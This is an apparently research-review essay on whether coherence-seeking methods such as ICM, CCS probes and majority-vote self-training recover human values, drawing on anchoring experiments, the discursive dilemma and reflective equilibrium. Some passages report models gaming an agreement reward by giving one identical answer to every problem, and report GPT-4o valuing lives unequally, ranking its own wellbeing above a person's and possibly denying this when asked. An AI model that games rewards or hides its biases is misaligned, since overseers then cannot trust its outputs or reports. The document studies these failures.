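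In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples showed that Alice dislikes capitalism and deliberately gives the wrong answer when the text is about a company. The prompt never stated her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means were less affected.

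Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film-review test, for example, a probe could have got the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" appeared in both places. Either way, it was not tracking the sentiment of the review.

Alice's case matters most for value examples. Knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people think helps predict internet text, so a language model probably represents many such sets of opinions. Each set can be as consistent as the truth. A developer who wants the opinions of Republicans must distinguish them from similar sets, such as what commentators write about Republicans and what Democrats imagine Republicans believe.

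### Asking for facts and getting politics

Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to more methods and more realistic data. They ran the salience tests on the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters and a confidence test on the one with 70 billion. The methods included probes such as CCS and several ways of prompting the model with examples, but not ICM itself. In its place they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute and which Shrivastava and colleagues had found to label about as accurately. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about ICM.

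The simplest test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to identify the correct one. The team then gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

- For sycophancy, the prompt added that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.
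- For punctuation, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy.
- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense. Most methods stayed within two points.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient feature. This is plausible but slightly circular, since the size of the damage is also the evidence for the salience. Unlike exclamation marks, a professor's opinion is also normally some evidence about the answer to a mathematics problem, so relying on it was a reasonable mistake.

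That excuse doesn't apply to the next test, which used political statements from the LIAR dataset. Each statement has two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions followed political stance, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the predictions still followed political stance more closely than correctness for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the outputs of many probes.

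The results were similar for online comments. Even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping sorted the comments by toxicity about as much as by explicitness, or more. But bootstrapping failed on the political statements, as the other methods did.

So naming a concept in the prompt may not be enough to make the labels match it. This is a problem for value examples because the name of the persona or quality is usually the only thing that specifies which concept to search for. A developer who asked for labels on "honesty" in political conversations might instead get labels that reflect which side the speaker is on.

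### Opinions scored like arithmetic

In the test that mixed mathematics with political value statements, Canavan and colleagues wanted only the value statements to get middling scores. One such statement was that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty.

To measure this, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. Suppose half of the solutions score +2 and the other half −2. If every political claim scores 0, the share is 100%. If the political claims also split between +2 and −2, it is 50%.

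Every method that was given no correct answers for these tasks scored below 60%. If a method's average scores for the political and mathematical items are equal, 60% means that its political scores are spread about 82% as widely as its mathematical ones. Some of the methods, including bootstrapping, distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical solutions well but were overconfident about politics. CCS scored low partly for a different reason. It separated the mathematical items from the political ones, which the artificial mixture made easy.

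ICM cannot record such doubt in its final labels, because it labels every case True or False. If a group is split on a question, or has never thought about it, the search will still return a definite label that fits the labels on related cases.

### Coherent preferences that people reject

The same gap appears when researchers ask language models about their own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The team presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

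They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. In their statistical model, every outcome has a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability, which is 0.5 when the averages are equal. Preferences are coherent in this sense if the formula fits them well and few of them run in circles. Random choices would put one triple of outcomes in four in a circle. For the largest models the figure was below 1%, and both measures of coherence improved as models grew.

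Many of the preferences were ones that few people would defend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers add that the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly.

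Coherence couldn't have prevented this, because no strict ranking contains circular preferences. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method on newer models. A summary of the original result ranks eleven nationalities, from Nigerians at the top to Americans at the bottom. Eleven nationalities can be ranked in almost 40 million ways, all equally coherent, and valuing everyone the same is just as coherent.

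Critics have questioned the numbers more than the coherence. In the original experiment, models chose between outcomes such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from a terminal illness. The question didn't state that the others would die. When one critic reran the experiment with the deaths spelled out, the value of an atheist's life fell from 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4, and the value of a Japanese life fell from 6.2 American lives to 1.7. The first author replied that the original question was deliberately about states of the world, not a choice between victims, and that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to 1.

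Mazeika and colleagues checked their results against translations, typing errors and different phrasings of the question, and found high correlations. But an exchange rate depends exponentially on the difference between two utilities, so a change in wording can alter the rate several-fold while hardly affecting the correlation across all outcomes.

Later work also suggests that the coherence may be partly a product of the question format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. It then compared the resulting rankings with the models' behaviour and reported a gap between the two. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes concurrent research that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models reveal through their behaviour.

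So these answers aren't enough to show that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans in a real emergency. But whatever the exact rates, the models' answers within one format were highly coherent and included valuations most people would reject. Larger models gave more coherent answers, but the unequal valuations didn't disappear.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A search like ICM can only find concepts the model already has. Training a model on its own agreement can make the problem worse, because the model changes until its answers agree with each other.

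In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times and, much as He and colleagues did, rewarded the answers that matched the majority. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as it had been at the start. On two of the three training sets, this matched the accuracy reached by training with the correct answers.

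On the third set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after 846 training steps, answered "0" both to a question about how much sucrose to dissolve and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct answer each time, but it got the full reward because all its attempts gave 0 as the final answer.

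Well before this point, a model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, but without a matching rise in accuracy, which levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit.

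Before any such training, how much agreement shows about correctness depends on how widely a model's wrong answers are spread. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out a condition for agreement to imply correctness and tested it on charts. They drew the same data in eight styles, so that the correct answer stayed the same, and asked models a question about each version. If the most common wrong answer never makes up more than a third of the wrong answers, it can't make up more than a third of all answers either. An answer with more than a third of the votes must then be correct (leaving aside chance variation in a small sample). If the wrong answers are all the same, even near-unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee correctness.

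In their data, the wrong answers were concentrated enough that the threshold was typically between two thirds and three quarters. True/False value labels have only one possible wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees a correct label.

Khanbayov and Kurban then trained a model on the answers its different readings agreed on. Accuracy fell in all five runs, by varying amounts. They explain that agreement had been informative because wrong answers were spread out, and that rewarding agreement removes this spread. Earlier work on natural images found that this kind of training helps, so the result doesn't hold everywhere.

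In some cases reported by He and colleagues, training on wrong majority answers still improved reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checks against correct answers. In its analysis, the answer depends on whether the errors across a batch of problems have something in common. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions can largely cancel out, while a shared error accumulates. A stereotype about a group is a shared error, so value labels look like one of the less favourable cases for relying on majority votes.

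### How much the remedies help

The consistency rules may have been too weak. *Co-rewarding* (2025) requires agreement across related versions of a question as well as between answers to the same one. In its mathematics experiments, plain majority voting declined sharply in every setting, while the stricter method remained stable and ended with the highest voting accuracy. Such a rule makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by giving one answer to everything, but it would help less against a stereotype, which a model is likely to apply however the question is phrased.

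Farquhar and colleagues doubt that any consistency rule would be enough to identify a model's own knowledge. Stricter rules would remove features like "Banana" and "Shed", but a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy every rule that the model's knowledge satisfies. They also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would explain, even though PCA ignores consistency. The consistency condition seems to have contributed little in those experiments.

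Other researchers try to improve the vote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes methods that discard uncertain majorities or intervene when the correct answer is disappearing from the votes, and concludes that consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness". *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) lists several more, including one that uses software tools to verify attempts before the votes are counted. It also offers a way to predict, before training, which questions are still open between the leading answers. Tools add evidence from outside the model, which is an advance for mathematics, but no tool can check whether Brazilians would endorse a judgement.

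Canavan and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 256 probes, hoping that some would have found the right concept. One version takes a majority vote of the probes and reverses any probe that disagrees with the majority more than half the time. Another gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy task with known answers, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger. They also trained single probes on both the easy answers and the CCS penalty. Some of these combinations resisted some distractions, and the PCA ensembles were the only methods to follow factual correctness on the political statements, but none was reliable across the tests. Voting can also repeat the original problem, because most of the probes may have found the most salient concept.

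*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, proposes replacing a model's values with those of a citizens' assembly. Training a model on the assembly's votes reduced the model's political bias, including on new scenarios. But the citizens were simulated by language models given profiles from US census data. Although the target comes from outside the trained model's existing preferences, it is still a model's estimate of what people want.

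Labels from real people address the problem more directly. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training, before accuracy collapses. For value examples, Mahbub and colleagues used four human labels per country, which helped most in Nigeria.

A few human labels can rule out most wrong concepts, but they are less likely to expose one that nearly always agrees with the right concept. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate concepts that are unrelated to one another, so that a wrong one matches any given human answer half the time. Ten answers to random questions will then rule out all but about one of the wrong concepts, so a handful of labels would probably have revealed the taste for sun poems. But if a wrong concept agrees with the right one on 95% of questions, there is a 60% chance that ten random questions will include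 none on which the two differ.

It is more efficient to ask people only about the questions on which rival sets of labels disagree. To find them, the developer needs more than one set, perhaps from searches with differently worded prompts. Mahbub and colleagues looked within a single set for the labels that fit worst. This can miss the problem, because when a whole set follows the wrong concept, the wrong labels may fit best.

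## Inconsistent values in people and in groups

The argument from coherence starts from the premise that a group's positions constrain one another, so some can be inferred from the rest. Mahbub and colleagues use the phrase "coherent value systems", which leaves open how coherent the values of real people and groups are. Experiments on individuals suggest that a person's answers can fit together well even when the first was arbitrary. A theorem about groups shows that the majority's opinions can contradict one another even if every member is perfectly consistent.

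### Prices that follow a random number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec had 55 business students value six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

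The digits have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth, but students with above-median digits named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others did. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one, so one student's prices would have looked sensible to anyone who saw only those.

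Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have in mind a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact price. For example, a student whose digits are 25 might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. Her preferences don't determine whether she accepts the offer at $25. But once she has accepted it, the better wine must be worth more than $25 to her too, and her later answers follow from a first answer that could easily have been no.

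More experience didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant high-pitched noise. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Each person then named the smallest payment they would accept. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in about the same proportions, and their prices were no closer together after nine rounds.

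When people bid against each other in small groups, the bids within a group usually converged, but the level they converged on depended on the starting number the experimenters had chosen. Groups that started from 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and groups that started from a dollar earned 59 cents.

In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered an offer for each, either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the reverse. At the first noise, 55% of those offered 10 cents accepted, as did 73% of those offered 90 cents, a gap that chance could explain. At the third noise, 41% of those offered 10 cents accepted and 82% of those offered 90 cents did, so the students were now responding to money as people with a settled price would. But the price they named for the third noise still depended on their first offer, averaging 45 cents if that offer was 10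 cents and 63 cents if it was 90.

The starting number changed the prices people gave, but not how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. This is some reason to prefer labels like "reply A preferred over reply B" to marks out of ten. Comparisons don't remove the problem completely, because people also gave arbitrary answers when they had to trade one bad experience for another. When they had to choose between a noise and a drink of vinegar and Gatorade, they put up with the noise for an average of 162 seconds if the first question had mentioned three minutes, and 82 seconds if it had mentioned one.

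### Smaller effects in later studies

In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment with students in a laboratory and found a much weaker anchoring effect. The correlations between the random number and the price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. The effect was no stronger for buying prices (willingness to pay, or WTP) than for selling prices (willingness to accept, or WTA), and it disappeared for lotteries. The goods and the setting were somewhat different from the original, and Fudenberg and colleagues accept that this could explain the gap.

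Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure to replicate. In the Data Colada blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that another team had announced a failure when its results were entirely consistent with the original.

The largest review of the evidence is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 measurements of how a starting number influences later judgements. The average effect is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, and stays large after correcting for unpublished null results. But the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random and when people have money at stake. Both conditions applied to the students who used their social security numbers, so the threefold differences in the original study are probably much larger than one should expect elsewhere.

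But even a modest effect matters for premise 1. If an arbitrary first answer can produce orderly later ones, then the order doesn't show that the answers reflect a stable value. Ariely and colleagues point out that people who remember their earlier choices and stick to them would never contradict themselves. An annotator who happens to pick the longer reply in the first few pairs might likewise keep picking the longer one.

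### Does inconsistency do any harm?

People can also rank the same two things in opposite orders when the question changes. In a 1971 experiment, one bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If these answers were used as value examples, the label from a direct comparison would contradict the label from separate ratings.

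Economists call this a preference reversal, and in theory it can cost people money. Suppose someone prices the risky bet at $5 and the safe one at $3 but would rather play the safe one. A trader can sell her the risky bet for $5, swap it for the safe one she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She has lost $2, and the trader can repeat the process. If people's inconsistencies regularly hurt them like this, a developer could argue that replacing their answers with more coherent ones helps them.

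Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence of such losses in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. They searched for studies of people who were repeatedly exploited because their preferences were circular, and found 107 articles, none of which contained a case. Another search found 1,036 articles on preference reversals. Only four had tested whether the reversals cost anyone money, and in those studies trading soon reduced the reversals or their cost. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of losing trades.

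This evidence is weaker than it may seem, since hardly anyone had looked for the losses. It is also awkward for anyone defending inconsistent answers, because people who gave up their reversals once they saw the cost may have come to regard them as mistakes. But nobody can trade against a person's views on parenting, so such inconsistencies may last indefinitely and do no harm. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) likewise found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer led to economic loss.

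Coherent beliefs can be disastrous. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that a similar belief in South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki led to about 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS, and 1% sure that it doesn't, violates the laws of probability but is much closer to the truth.

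### Majorities that contradict themselves

Now suppose every member of a group is consistent. Three voters consider whether taxes should fall (A), whether defence spending should rise (B), and whether both should happen.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority contradicts itself by accepting A, accepting B and rejecting the two together, even though no individual voter does. This can happen because only Voter 1 belongs to both the majority for A and the majority for B. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that there was a valid contract and another that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds the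 defendant liable.

In an example from List and Pettit, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so two out of three accept each condition, but all three reject the sacrifice. Following the majority's view on each condition to its logical conclusion would be coherent, but it would commit the workers to a decision that none of them supports.

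Such conflicts can arise in ordinary groups. If opinions on A and B are unrelated and equally popular, majorities support A and B separately but not together whenever the support for each is above 50% but below about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly a half. The Pew figures on how Republicans see men and women may contain such a conflict. 89% said "basically different" about physical abilities and 53% said it about the workplace, so between 42% and 53% said it about both. The published percentages aren't enough to tell whether that share is a majority.

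This is a problem when the correct label is the group's most common answer, as in Mahbub and colleagues' survey tests. The correct labels for the three voters are Yes, Yes and No. Every logically consistent set of labels gets at least one of these wrong, so a method that always returned a consistent set would mislabel this group, no matter how much information the model had about it.

"Most voters accept A", "most voters accept B" and "most voters reject the two together" are all true, and they don't conflict as claims about a vote. A model that distinguished the vote from any single voter's views could get all three labels right. The difficulty arises only if the search treats the labels as the opinions of one imagined Republican or Brazilian, which is how Mahbub and colleagues describe a persona. Nobody seems to have checked whether a base model does this when a claim begins "most Republicans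 would answer". ICM counts contradictions between pairs of labels, so it would find none here either way. But if the model predicts that someone who accepts A and B will accept both together, mutual predictability will favour changing one of the labels.

### No voting rule avoids the problem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than simple majority voting would always give consistent results. List and Pettit prove that none does, if the rule has to meet three conditions:

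- It works for every combination of opinions that individually consistent people could hold.
- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all statements alike, so that the verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way each time.

They call a result consistent if the group accepts exactly one of each statement and its negation, and also accepts whatever follows logically from the statements it accepts. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge A, B, "A and B" and "not both A and B".

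The table above nearly proves the result for three people. If a rule treats all people alike and all statements alike, its verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept A, two accept B, and two accept "not both", so the rule must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, it must accept "A and B" because it rejected "not both". But "A and B" implies A, which the rule also rejected.

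A group can avoid the inconsistency by giving up one of the requirements, and a developer could do the equivalent with labels in each case. One way is to treat some questions as basic and derive the other answers from them. If A and B are basic, the three voters want both changes. If the joint question is basic, they don't, and the majority's answer on taxes or defence has to be rejected. People often disagree about which questions are basic, so the developer would be making a choice that the group hasn't made.

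Another way to avoid inconsistency is to label only the statements with overwhelming support and leave the rest blank. With k connected questions, the labels are sure to be consistent if more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports each one. That threshold is two thirds for three questions, but 99.4% for 180, the number Mahbub and colleagues used for each country. Few survey answers would have that much support. A developer could also copy all of one member's answers, which would be as coherent as that person but would represent nobody else.

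The last way to avoid the problem depends on which views the group's members hold. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that the problem disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle, so the majority is consistent if that person is. The three voters can't form such a line, because it fails on "A and B" with Voter 1 in the middle, on B with Voter 2 in the middle, and on A with Voter 3 in the middle.

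Premise 1 is therefore safest for groups whose members differ mainly along one dimension, such as left to right. Mahbub and colleagues report results that loosely fit this. They describe party membership as a guide to people's positions on some issues, but say that views within each party vary a good deal on others. ICM's examples significantly improved the model's predictions for Democrats and Republicans on the American survey, but not for independents. This could also be because people write less about what independents think.

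### What a filter takes out

Coherence filters remove mistaken labels, but they also remove labels that record a group's real exceptions to its usual pattern. They can also remove evidence of conflicts between values. For example, someone may think that a doctor should be honest with a patient about a grim prognosis, but that a guest should be kind and praise a dull wedding speech. If most of the other labels favour honesty, the label on the speech looks like a mistake, even though it may be the only example that shows when this person thinks kindness matters more than honesty.

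The same happens to minority views. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts annotators' disagreements over pairs of replies by cause, using 100 examples from each of two datasets. Annotators disagreed about length, formatting, and replies that suited readers with different backgrounds and goals. For some requests, the choice was a matter of taste. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better.

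Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer replies overall, which could be true even if many of them prefer short ones. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators like long replies and 30 like short ones, and each labels one pair in which only the length differs. A filter that selects the most coherent subset would keep the 70 labels that favour length and drop the other 30, even though those 30 were correct for the people who gave them. A model trained on the remaining labels would predict that everyone likes long replies. With all 100 labels, it could at least have learned that opinions were divided.

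Mahbub and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2025, write that the data used to train chat models still contain conflicting preferences and that standard methods select one perspective from among them. Separate examples for each persona help when personas disagree with each other, but not when people disagree within a persona, such as among Republicans.

### Asking the same people again

Some disagreement is noise, because annotators get tired, misread a question or press the wrong key. A developer who kept every odd label to respect minority views would also keep many of these errors. *Diverging Preferences* sorts disagreements by having researchers read the examples. This can suggest why two people might differ, but it can't show that either would give the same answer next week.

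A developer can find out whether annotators have different preferences or answer inconsistently by asking the same people again. Suppose that 30% of annotators choose reply B and the rest choose reply A. Everyone might prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time, or 30% of them might firmly prefer B. A single round of labels would look the same in both cases. In a second round, only about 30% of the people who chose B would choose it again in the first case, while all of them would in the second.

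Most cases will lie in between, and two rounds are enough to estimate the mixture if everyone slips equally often and independently each time. With a slip rate of e, the share of people who change their answer is 2e(1 − e). If 18% change, e is 10%. Let m be the share who really prefer B. The share who choose B in the first round is then

0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)

which has to equal 0.30, so m is 25%. Three quarters of the labels for B came from people who meant them, and the rest were slips. A filter that dropped them all as noise would have been wrong about most of them.

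The second round should come late enough for people to have forgotten their first answers, or they may repeat them to be consistent. Even then, a stable answer can be arbitrary. The people who named prices for an unpleasant noise kept to their different levels for nine rounds, so repeating the question would have made those prices look like firm preferences. The experimenters could tell that the prices were arbitrary because they had given different people different starting numbers. A developer can do something similar by randomly varying the order of the questions, the order of the two replies and the wording. If the answers change with these, they depend on something the annotators would probably not want to matter.

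Someone may also change an answer on purpose because they noticed that it clashed with their other views, so a changed answer isn't always noise. The section on coherence reached through reflection covers this process.

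## Coherence reached through reflection

People who notice that two of their value judgements clash often change one of them, or look for a difference between the cases that would let them keep both. Many philosophers think this is how a person works out what they value. If so, coherence may be part of what makes a judgement one the person endorses, as well as a sign that they endorse it.

The impossibility theorems show that no measure of coherence is a fully reliable guide to claims that are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, such as a claim about who committed a robbery. Coherence would have a different role if endorsing a judgement meant still accepting it after comparing it with one's other judgements. Resolving a clash would then be part of coming to endorse the judgements that remain, rather than a way to estimate a hidden fact about one's values.

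### From first judgements to an equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls called this process reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which a person makes when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. These judgements can be about particular cases or general matters.

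Rawls would also leave out judgements that a person makes hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is a reason to expect a judgement to be rejected later, not a reason to exclude it from the start. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right views who is also weakly inclined towards equality. If he has to set that judgement aside, he loses the one thing that might have changed his mind. A coherence filter on value examples carries a similar risk, because it removes inconsistent labels before anyone has thought about them.

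The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgements. Suppose she thinks a doctor should tell a patient the truth about a grim prognosis, and concludes that honesty always comes first. Then she remembers that she would praise a dull wedding speech. She can revise her judgement and decide that the praise would be wrong, or revise the principle and limit it to cases where the listener needs the truth to act. She is in equilibrium when her judgements and principles agree, though a new case or argument can always restart the process.

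In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she looks only for principles that match her initial judgements and corrects a few irregularities. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may end up with a completely different outlook. Rawls and Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, both favoured the wide version. Ideally, it would include every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Nobody can consider them all, and Rawls himself compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals. In practice, people stop when they have dealt with the alternatives they know about.

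Daniels added that background theories need some independent support. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this with the theory that people are never responsible for their choices. If she holds the theory only because it leads to the conclusion she wanted, it adds nothing to her case. The label search has a version of this problem, since two near-paraphrases can each make the other's label predictable. Qiu and colleagues compare the philosophers' dispute over circular support to the difference between predicting each label from the earlier ones and predicting it from all the others, as ICM does.

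### A search that consults nobody

Mahbub and colleagues write that reflective equilibrium motivated their approach. The two processes look alike, since ICM also revises judgements gradually until they fit together better. But in reflective equilibrium, a person revises judgements she already holds.

Even an elegant principle can affect the outcome of her reflection only if it convinces her. In ICM, the base model's probabilities determine the labels, so the label on the Republican parenting item could change from True to False without any Republican reconsidering their views.

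The survey items concern the answer most Republicans would give, not the answer they would reach after reflection, and the model learned about Republicans from text that people mostly wrote without going through anything like Rawls's process. This makes it hard to read the model's answers as predictions of what Republicans would conclude if they did reconsider. Even a perfect prediction of that conclusion would not mean that they had accepted it.

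Reflective equilibrium and ICM also treat starting judgements differently. In reflective equilibrium, a person's starting judgements can carry some weight, but she can still overrule them. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the rejection of racial discrimination, as only "provisional fixed points". ICM starts from random labels, which nobody believes, so there is no reason to preserve them. The closest thing it has to a starting judgement is the model's prior, which influences the labels throughout but isn't a judgement that any member of the group has made. Mahbub and colleagues did add a few human labels for three countries, but the search could not change them.

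ICM also has only labels, with no separate principles. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Rawls, in a later book, described reflective equilibrium as agreement among judgements "at all levels of generality", which doesn't require a separate category for principles. A developer could likewise add general items to the search, such as the claim that honesty matters more than kindness, and have ICM label them together with the cases.

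The last step, in which the person accepts the result, would be harder to add. Nobody from the thirteen countries saw Mahbub and colleagues' labels and had a chance to object to them.

A language model could still help people who are doing the reflecting themselves. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that models could compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgements. He also warns that they may write polished reconciliations where people really disagree. Someone reflecting with a model's help could treat ICM's labels as proposals, reject some, and perhaps discover that a label she disliked followed from something she believed.

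### Starting from bad judgements

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is no reason to think it credible. If none of her starting judgements is credible, making them fit together won't make them credible, and she may end up with a coherent fiction. Similarly, if independent witnesses are right no more often than chance, their agreement is no evidence that what they say is true.

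The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process of examining one's judgements and often changing them. This reply works better for wide equilibrium than for narrow. Views that someone has tested against rival principles and the available evidence do seem to have more in their favour than views she has never thought about. Other defenders point out that people also have beliefs about which of their judgements to trust. For example, someone may know that she is harsh when she is tired. Brandt could ask why those beliefs are credible, though many are ordinary factual beliefs that people can check.

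Some philosophers accept part of the objection. Catherine Elgin holds that coherence has to rest on commitments that were already reasonable to hold. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we cannot avoid relying on human judgement, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. Even if that is true, it shows only that rival methods face Brandt's problem too.

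Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made a related objection in 2010. Someone could be well informed, calm, disinterested and confident, and still judge that people are morally required to kill at random. Rawls's conditions concern how a person makes a judgement, not its content, so they would not exclude this one. If the person holds it firmly enough, he can adjust everything else to fit it and reach equilibrium.

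An obvious remedy is to exclude unreasonable judgements at the start. Most defenders refuse, because they would need a moral standard to decide what is unreasonable, and the process is supposed to produce such standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the would-be killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that following scientific procedure doesn't help him. Scanlon adds that we can accept that someone has reflected carefully without having to think their conclusions are justified.

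Scanlon's reply seems right, but it separates being in equilibrium from being justified, so reaching equilibrium doesn't settle whether a person's values are good. Both objections are much stronger against the claim that equilibrium justifies moral beliefs than against the claim that it shows what a person endorses, because people can endorse terrible things. A developer who set out to match endorsed values would have to match the random killer's too, or find a reason other than endorsement to leave them out.

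Reflection may also fail to remove arbitrary influences. The students who named higher prices because of their social security numbers presumably would not have wanted the numbers to affect their answers. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers too, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people who learn about these effects can correct for them. This is easier for a developer, who can vary the order of the questions, than for someone thinking alone, who meets the cases in only one order.

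### A model with seven sentences

Critics also complain that reflective equilibrium is too vague to tell anyone what to do. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered this with a formal model that a computer can run. It represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences, together with the logical connections between them. A person accepts or rejects some of the sentences, and these are her commitments. She also has a theory, which is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The model scores the combination on three qualities:

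- Account: how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments.
- Systematicity: how few principles the theory needs for the number of consequences it has.
- Faithfulness: how many of her initial commitments she has kept.

In their main examples, the total is

0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The person first picks the theory that scores highest with her current commitments. She then picks the commitments that score highest with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that no step lowers the score.

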